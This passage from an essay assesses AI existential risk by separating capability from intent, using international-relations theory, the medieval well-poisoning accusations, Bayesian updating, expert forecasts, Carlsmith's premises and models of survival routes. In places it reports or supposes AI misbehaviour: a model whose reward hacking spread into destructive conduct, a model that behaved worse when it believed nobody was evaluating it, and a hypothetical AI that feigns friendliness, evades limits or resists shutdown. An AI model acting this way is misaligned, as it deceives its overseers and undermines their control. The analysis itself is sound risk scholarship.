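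Amodei also describes how something closer to hostility might develop. In one Anthropic experiment, researchers told Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, apparently came to regard itself as a bad person, and then behaved destructively in other ways. The researchers solved this by telling Claude that it was allowed to cheat because this would help them understand the tasks. It could then cheat without taking on a bad character. Amodei runs the company that makes Claude, so he has an interest in presenting such problems as solvable. But the experiment suggests that a harmful character could come from a detail of training, without any calculation about power and regardless of how intelligent the model is.

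### How states judge one another's intentions

Governments have long had to decide whether a powerful neighbour is a dangerous one. In 1958 the American political scientist J. David Singer summarised how they do it:

Perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent

A threat can be estimated by multiplying ability by intention, so if either is zero, so is the threat. The United States doesn't plan for an attack by Britain, although Britain has nuclear weapons. Risk analysts now assess AI in a similar way.

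Singer also worried that governments don't estimate capability and intent separately. They can count a rival's tanks but can't see its plans, so they tend to infer the plans from the tanks. Capability then enters the formula twice. If a government's estimate of hostile intent rises in proportion to its estimate of capability, a rival that doubles its army will look four times as threatening, even if its intentions haven't changed. Someone who infers that an AI is hostile because it is powerful makes the same error.

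In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Robert Jervis, another American political scientist, found that leaders often see other states as more hostile, and their actions as more carefully planned, than they really are. Leaders also assume that everyone can see that their own country's weapons are for defence. Two peaceful countries can therefore frighten each other into an arms race. But Jervis didn't think governments should always assume good intentions. In the 1930s, British leaders believed Hitler was less hostile than he was.

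In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), John Mearsheimer of the University of Chicago argues that a state can never be certain of another's intentions, which may also change, and that nobody will rescue it if it guesses wrong. A state that wants to survive therefore has to prepare for what its rivals could do. The same reasoning supports preparing against a powerful AI without claiming to know that it is hostile. It is also a reason not to rely too heavily on an AI's current good behaviour, because a company can replace a well-behaved model with a new one within months.

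An AI is only partly comparable to a foreign power, because developers choose how to train it and can study it in ways that no government can study a foreign leader. They can rerun an incident with small changes and measure the model's internal activity, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. These methods are imperfect. Amodei reports that a test model behaved worse when researchers altered its internal workings so that it believed nobody was evaluating it. Even so, the methods offer some way to investigate an AI's intentions separately from its abilities.

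An AI's capability, however, may be harder to judge than an army's. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of its abilities are often wrong. This uncertainty makes Mearsheimer's advice to plan around capability harder to follow.

Between states, planning for the worst can provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. An AI that valued its continued operation might likewise have more reason to act against people preparing to destroy it. Jervis argued in a later article that this problem is less severe when others can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Storing grain and spare parts and limiting what an AI can access don't threaten anyone, so they should be unlikely to provoke an attack. Some limits might still obstruct an AI's goals, and that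 could give it a reason to evade them.

Planning for the worst can make things more dangerous, most clearly between governments. Rendall and colleagues argue that if the United States and China each fear that the other will build superintelligence first, both have a reason to hurry and to cut back on safety work. Each government's caution about the other would then increase the risk that AI escapes everyone's control.

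### The well-poisoning accusations

People in medieval Europe inferred hostile intent from an ability that nobody had. In 1321 rumours spread in France that people with leprosy were plotting to poison the wells, and that Jews and the Muslim king of Granada were paying them. The authorities burned many of the accused. When the Black Death arrived in 1348, similar accusations spread against Jews. Officials in Savoy tortured Jewish prisoners into confessing to a poisoning plot and sent reports of the confessions to other cities. In February 1349 people in Strasbourg murdered hundreds of Jews, perhaps as many as 2,000, although the plague hadn't yet reached the city.

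The accusers claimed that a small and vulnerable minority could kill a continent by poisoning its wells. No group could have done so, and even modern poisoners with far better chemistry have killed very few people through drinking water. But once people believed in the plot, the deaths appeared to prove that the supposed poisoners could kill, and this supposed ability made their supposed hatred seem more dangerous.

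Pope Clement VI pointed out in 1348 that Jews were dying of the plague too, and that it was killing people where no Jews lived. The deaths would have looked the same without a plot, so they were no evidence of one.

Bad reasoning was only part of the cause of the killings. Hatred of Jews was much older than the plague, and some of the killers owed their victims money. The comparison with AI is limited, because researchers have measured some of what AI systems can do, whereas the alleged poisoners' abilities were imaginary. But Clement's test applies to any claim about hidden intentions. Before treating an event as evidence of hostility, one should ask how likely it would have been without hostility.

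### What a period without an attack shows

The same test works for events that don't happen. People have used capable AI systems for several years and none has tried to wipe out humanity, which might seem to show that they aren't hostile. How much it shows depends on what a hostile AI would have done in that time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

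Chance of hostility after a quiet period = (*h* × *q*) ÷ (*h* × *q* + 1 − *h*)

Here *h* is the chance of hostility beforehand and *q* is the chance that a hostile AI would have stayed quiet. The formula assumes that an AI with no hostility would never attack. Suppose someone starts by thinking that there is a 10 per cent chance that a certain AI is hostile. If a hostile AI would have attacked half the time, a quiet period lowers that chance by almost half:

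(0.10 × 0.50) ÷ (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90) ≈ 5.3 per cent

If a hostile AI would have attacked only 5 per cent of the time, the quiet period tells us very little:

(0.10 × 0.95) ÷ (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 9.5 per cent

The second figure is probably the better guide to present systems. A hostile AI might stay quiet because it isn't yet able to win, or because it is waiting for a better opportunity, like the AI Bostrom described that pretends to be friendly. Ten quiet periods like the second one would lower the probability of hostility to about 6.2 per cent if a hostile AI had an independent 5 per cent chance of attacking in each. But if it were waiting for robots to replace human workers, it would stay quiet in all ten, and we would learn almost nothing from the extra time.

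Harmful incidents can be ambiguous as well. Keep the 10 per cent starting point, and suppose that a hostile AI would break into a real company half the time during a certain kind of test, while a merely reckless one would do so a fifth of the time. After a break-in, the chance that the AI is hostile is:

(0.10 × 0.50) ÷ (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.20) ≈ 22 per cent

The incident more than doubles the probability that the AI is hostile, but recklessness is still the more likely explanation. Damage that didn't help with the AI's task would be stronger evidence of hostility.

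Extinction raises a further difficulty, because nobody would survive to learn from it. However dangerous the world is, everyone who looks back over history will find that humanity has never gone extinct. Some philosophers conclude that our survival so far is no evidence about the danger. The philosopher John Leslie argues against this with the example of a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could never have observed his own death, but he would still be right to suspect that they hadn't meant to kill him.

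Whichever view is right, people can't estimate the risk of extinction by counting past extinctions, as they might estimate the risk of floods. They can count failed attacks and smaller disasters, which leave survivors to investigate. But an AI that waited until it was almost certain to win might make no failed attempts for people to learn from.

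## Expert forecasts and how risk assessments combine ability and intention

Researchers have no past human extinctions to count, so they ask people for their judgement. The answers differ enormously, partly because surveys ask different questions. Some ask about the death of every human, others about any disaster that kills a million people, and others about a permanent loss of control. The surveys cover periods ranging from five years to several thousand.

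### Estimates of extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The participants were 89 superforecasters, who had unusually good records of predicting events about a year ahead, and 80 experts, most of whom studied particular risks such as AI or pandemics. They first forecast alone, then exchanged arguments in teams and revised their answers.

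The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. For a disaster in which AI killed at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12 per cent and 2.1 per cent. Both groups therefore thought that even a disaster on this scale would probably leave survivors, which fits RAND's view that killing everyone would be very hard.

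Months of argument barely narrowed the gap between the groups. Superforecasters generally do better on short-range questions, but on AI they did worse. They gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 per cent. Models from Google and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. This is only a limited reason to doubt the superforecasters' low figure for extinction, because they could be wrong about how soon AI becomes capable and still be right that it won't kill everyone.

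AI Impacts, a research group, asked 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 about a broader outcome, covering both extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5 per cent. Another version of the question, which specified that the cause would be people's inability to control AI, had a median answer of 10 per cent, even though a narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it. Different researchers answered the two versions, so no individual's answers were inconsistent, but the change of wording seems to have doubled the estimate.

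### Estimates of catastrophe

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds, in this case three, and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The experts estimated how likely each risk was to cause various levels of harm by late 2030. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or less measurable harm on a similar scale, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

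They gave one set of estimates for business as usual and another for a world in which governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| People using AI for weapons or cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
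| AI that pursues unintended goals | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

These numbers are far higher than the tournament's, but the study's threshold for catastrophe is much lower. A disaster on the scale of Hurricane Katrina, which cost about $160 billion in 2021 dollars, would count as catastrophic without coming close to defeating humanity. The tournament's threshold was about 800 million deaths, and Saeri and colleagues report that forecasts for outcomes of that kind by 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent. The study doesn't estimate the risk of extinction, so its 21.5 per cent figure can't be quoted as such an estimate.

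Saeri and colleagues warn that the figures summarise experts' beliefs, not measured frequencies. They kept the description of the precautions short, so experts may have imagined different ones. The figures also can't be added together, because one disaster could count under several headings.

The table's top risk is close to a rating of ability alone, because it covers harm from AI systems with skills such as deception, hacking or designing weapons, whether the cause is a malicious person, an AI with the wrong goals or an accident. The experts gave slightly lower odds to AI that pursues unintended goals, but the margins of error are too wide to rank the two risks with confidence.

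### Figures from well-known individuals

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic brought the subject to public attention in September 2026, and journalists collected estimates from well-known people. Evan Hubinger gave his estimate that month in reply to Coxon. Axios listed the other estimates below, most of which were from earlier years.

| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
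| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Above 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10–20% | "Doom", undefined | None given |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome | None given |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Around 20% | "Doom", undefined | None given |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "Doom", undefined | None given |
| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | Much less likely than a nuclear holocaust | "Doom", undefined | None given |

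Only Hubinger's figure has both a clear outcome and a date, so only his can be compared with the tournament's. Spread evenly, a 10 per cent risk over ten years is about 1 per cent a year. The superforecasters' 0.38 per cent over 78 years is about 0.005 per cent a year, roughly 200 times lower. The risk probably varies from year to year, but that can't explain most of a gap this large.

Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, gives a probability himself, but he told CNN that "anybody who estimates probabilities like that is really just making a wild guess". An expert's guess can help distinguish a serious risk from a negligible one, but it isn't precise enough to distinguish 10 per cent from 20 per cent. Several of these guesses are close together, but that adds little support because the forecasters have been reading and answering one another for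 years.

### Whether anyone could prove the claims wrong

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, has a more basic objection. In the CNN article that Scripps News republished, she argues that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, meaning that some possible evidence could prove them wrong. Otherwise, she says, they resemble religious arguments. Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University similarly thinks that appeals to an unfathomable superintelligence are fine in casual conversation, but that laws need a chain of measurable physical evidence.

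A flat prediction that AI will kill everyone by 2036 is falsifiable, because anyone alive in 2037 would prove it wrong. Hubinger's claim is harder to test. He thought people would most likely survive until 2036, so their survival wouldn't refute him, and if everyone died, nobody would be left to evaluate the claim.

Nate Soares of MIRI replies that the details of how people would die don't matter, because an AI that had improved itself would find methods that people can't imagine. This strengthens Khlaaf's objection, because if the method could be anything, showing that a particular method would fail doesn't count against the prediction. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project has done more to answer the objection by publishing scenarios of how AI might develop. People can check the early steps of these scenarios as the years pass, although CNN's reporter complained that even the most optimistic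 one has machines taking over at some vague point.

Forecasters can be tested on many smaller predictions. If a forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance of rain on each of a hundred days and it rains on half of them, the forecasts were poor, though a single day would show little. The Mathematical Olympiad forecasts were a test of this kind, and both groups did badly. Doing well on such tests would make a forecaster more credible about the speed of AI progress. It would be weaker evidence that they can forecast extinction, because nobody can practise that.

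The dispute may also be easier to investigate than it sounds. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to identify the reasoning behind opinions on AI in Lex Fridman podcast interviews, and compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones. The two sides mostly disagreed about forecasts and about what would cause what, and rarely about present facts. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what today's AI can do, but disagree about how fast its abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure.

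The guests on one podcast may not represent the whole debate. If Koçak and colleagues are right about what divides them, though, evidence could settle some of the disagreement, because the two sides don't want different things. But the best evidence about whether people could recover from a very powerful AI's first serious failure would come only when that failure happened.

### Carlsmith's six premises

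Splitting the risk into steps makes it easier to see which parts can be assessed with evidence. The best-known attempt is by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he set out six premises and estimated how likely each was to be true by 2070 if all the earlier ones were. A group of superforecasters assessed the same premises in 2023.

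| Premise | What it mainly concerns | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can affordably build AI that beats the best humans at important tasks, makes plans and understands how power works | Ability | 65% | 80% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | Human motives | 80% | 90% |
| 3. It is much harder to build such AI without a tendency to seek power in unintended ways than to build AI that has this tendency but still looks attractive to use | The AI's aims | 40% | 58% |
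| 4. Some of these systems do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | The AI's aims and access | 65% | 25% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | Ability to overcome resistance | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | Values | 95% | 40% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's figures gives:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5 per cent

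In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. He defines an "existential catastrophe" as an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be, even if nobody dies, so his estimate is of disempowerment rather than extinction.

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the early steps. Their first three figures imply a 42 per cent chance that people will be able to build powerful AI, have strong reasons to, and find safe versions much harder to build, while his imply 21 per cent. The largest gap was on premise 5, where they thought it one-eighth as likely as he did that the damage would grow into the defeat of everyone. So they disagreed with him mainly about how easily AI could overcome human resistance, which they thought would be very hard.

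The superforecasters' results also show a weakness of the method. Their six figures multiply to about 0.2 per cent, but their overall estimate was 1 per cent. Carlsmith warns that people may give too low a figure for a premise because they find it hard to imagine fully that all the earlier ones are true. People also dislike giving very high probabilities, so an argument with more steps tends to produce a lower answer. When he tried low and high values for his own premises, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent. He regards his estimate as a lower bound because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true.

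### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, approach the problem from the other end and ask how humanity might survive. The three philosophers describe four routes:

- Technical plateau: the science proves too hard, so nobody ever builds extremely powerful AI.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans it.
- Alignment: powerful AI exists, but its goals don't lead it to destroy people.
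- Oversight: powerful AI with dangerous goals exists, but people reliably detect it and switch it off.

Both plateaus limit AI's ability. Alignment concerns its intention, and oversight concerns whether an AI that tried to destroy humanity would succeed. Humanity is destroyed only if all four routes to survival fail, so the calculation multiplies their chances of failure, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier routes have failed. The columns below show the chance of success that different hypothetical people might give each route.

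| Route | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Believer in alignment | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Chance that humanity is destroyed | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's estimate of the chance of destruction is more than 6,000 times the strong optimist's, although their estimates for any one route differ by at most a factor of nine. Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist is unreasonable, because every route has serious problems. AI research is attracting large amounts of money and talent, a ban would need rival countries to agree, companies will train AI to compete on behalf of some people against others, and all safety measures sometimes fail. They conclude that the risk is at least about 5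 per cent. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of 80 per cent would have to give alignment and oversight a combined chance of more than 75 per cent to get below 5 per cent.

That requirement is less demanding than it sounds. A 60 per cent chance for alignment and a 50 per cent chance for oversight would meet it:

0.20 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 4 per cent

The result also looks worse because Cappelen and colleagues ask about survival over a few thousand years, whereas Carlsmith stops at 2070. If oversight had a one in a thousand chance of failing disastrously each year, the chance of at least one such failure would be about 4 per cent over 44 years and 63 per cent over a thousand years. Their unusual definition of destruction includes extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. If an AI took over the world's governments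 but otherwise let people live as they liked, humanity would be disempowered but would still count as having survived.

In their replies to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept a possible fifth route to human survival, in which AI systems that share human aims restrain those that don't. They also accept Leonard Dung's point that they may have missed other routes, which makes their risk estimate an upper bound. They doubt that the estimate is much too high, and compare their method to predicting whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons to stay away. The list is never complete, but friends seldom stay away for a reason that isn't on it. The method is less reliable than this comparison suggests, because nobody has the experience with species surviving superintelligence that everyone has with people missing parties.

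### How much depends on the estimate of intention

A simpler product shows how ability and intention combine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 0.8 chance that some AI becomes capable of defeating humanity, a 0.5 chance that it gets the access it needs, and a 0.3 chance that an attempt would succeed. If the chance that it makes an attempt is 0.02, the overall risk is:

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.0024, or 0.24 per cent

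If the chance of an attempt is 0.5, the risk is:

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.06, or 6 per cent

Changing only the estimate of intention changes the result 25-fold. Two people who agree completely about what AI will be able to do could therefore disagree about whether the risk is small or serious enough to stop development at once. The other factors in this example could raise the result far less. Certainty that AI will have the capability would add only a quarter to it, and certainty that an attempt would succeed would roughly triple it.

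The multiplication is correct only if each number takes the others into account. An AI might be more inclined to attack when it is likelier to win, for example. Suppose that in half of all cases the chance of an attempt is 0.9 and the chance of success is 0.5, and that in the other half both are 0.1. The averages are still 0.5 and 0.3, but the risk is now:

0.8 × 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1) ÷ 2 = 9.2 per cent

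A higher chance of an attempt could also go with a lower chance of success, because the AI systems most inclined to attack might be reckless ones that act too early and give themselves away. If a 0.9 chance of an attempt goes with a 0.1 chance of success, and a 0.1 chance of an attempt with a 0.5 chance of success, the risk falls to 2.8 per cent. Access also depends on the other factors, because people give more of it to systems that seem to behave well, including any that are only pretending.

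### Acting on ability alone, or giving credit for good conduct

A government or company that can't determine an AI system's intentions can restrict any system capable enough to be dangerous. Alternatively, it can relax the restrictions when there is evidence that a system behaves well.

Anthropic reported in a September 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests) that its model had reached a weapons-related threshold, but rated the risk from misalignment, meaning harm from the model's own unintended aims, as "low". These judgements are compatible. The threshold concerns how much the model could help a person do harm, so reaching it is a reason for safeguards however well the model behaves. Misalignment risk depends on what the model tends to do by itself and what it could get away with. Readers can't tell from a single word such as "low" how much of the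 reassurance comes from the model's good conduct and how much from the limits of its abilities, which matters because the next model will probably be more able.

One reason to act on ability alone is that ability is easier to check than intention. Testers can see whether a model completes an attack, but a model that behaves well in a test may have recognised that it was being tested. Human intentions are hard to check too. According to the Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times, Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help with a research proposal to make a mosquito-borne virus progressively more harmful. Anthropic said that such research could lead to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus. Even a model with good aims can't always tell which of these a user wants. Someone who stole a model could also retrain it to stop refusing.

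But a rule based only on ability treats a model that has broken into real companies the same as an equally able one that never has. It gives developers no reason to make their models better behaved. As AI improves, more models will cross any fixed threshold, including the ones people most want to use for designing vaccines or repairing software. The rule would then either block much useful work, or people would push to weaken it.

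Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar choice in law. Governments could require a licence before release, based partly on tests for dangerous abilities, or they could let companies release models without one and hold them liable for any accidents. Liability rewards good conduct, because a company whose model does no harm pays nothing. It works for ordinary accidents but not for human extinction, which would leave no courts and nobody to compensate.

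The invented example suggests how much credit good conduct should earn. Suppose a regulator has evidence that the chance of an attempt is only 0.02, but thinks there is a one in ten chance that the evidence is misleading and the true figure is 0.5. The risk is then:

0.9 × 0.24% + 0.1 × 6% ≈ 0.82 per cent

Good conduct has cut the risk from 6 per cent to about 0.8 per cent. Nearly three-quarters of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the evidence is wrong, and even a perfect record in the same kind of test wouldn't reduce that part of the risk much if the model could recognise the test. Cutting the AI's chance of getting the access it needs from 0.5 to 0.05 would lower the risk tenfold, to about 0.08 per cent, whatever its aims, but it would also rule out many of the jobs that people want the AI to do. A regulator could reasonably keep strict limits on access to laboratories,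 weapons and power grids, however good a model's record, and give models with good records more freedom in work where people could undo a mistake.
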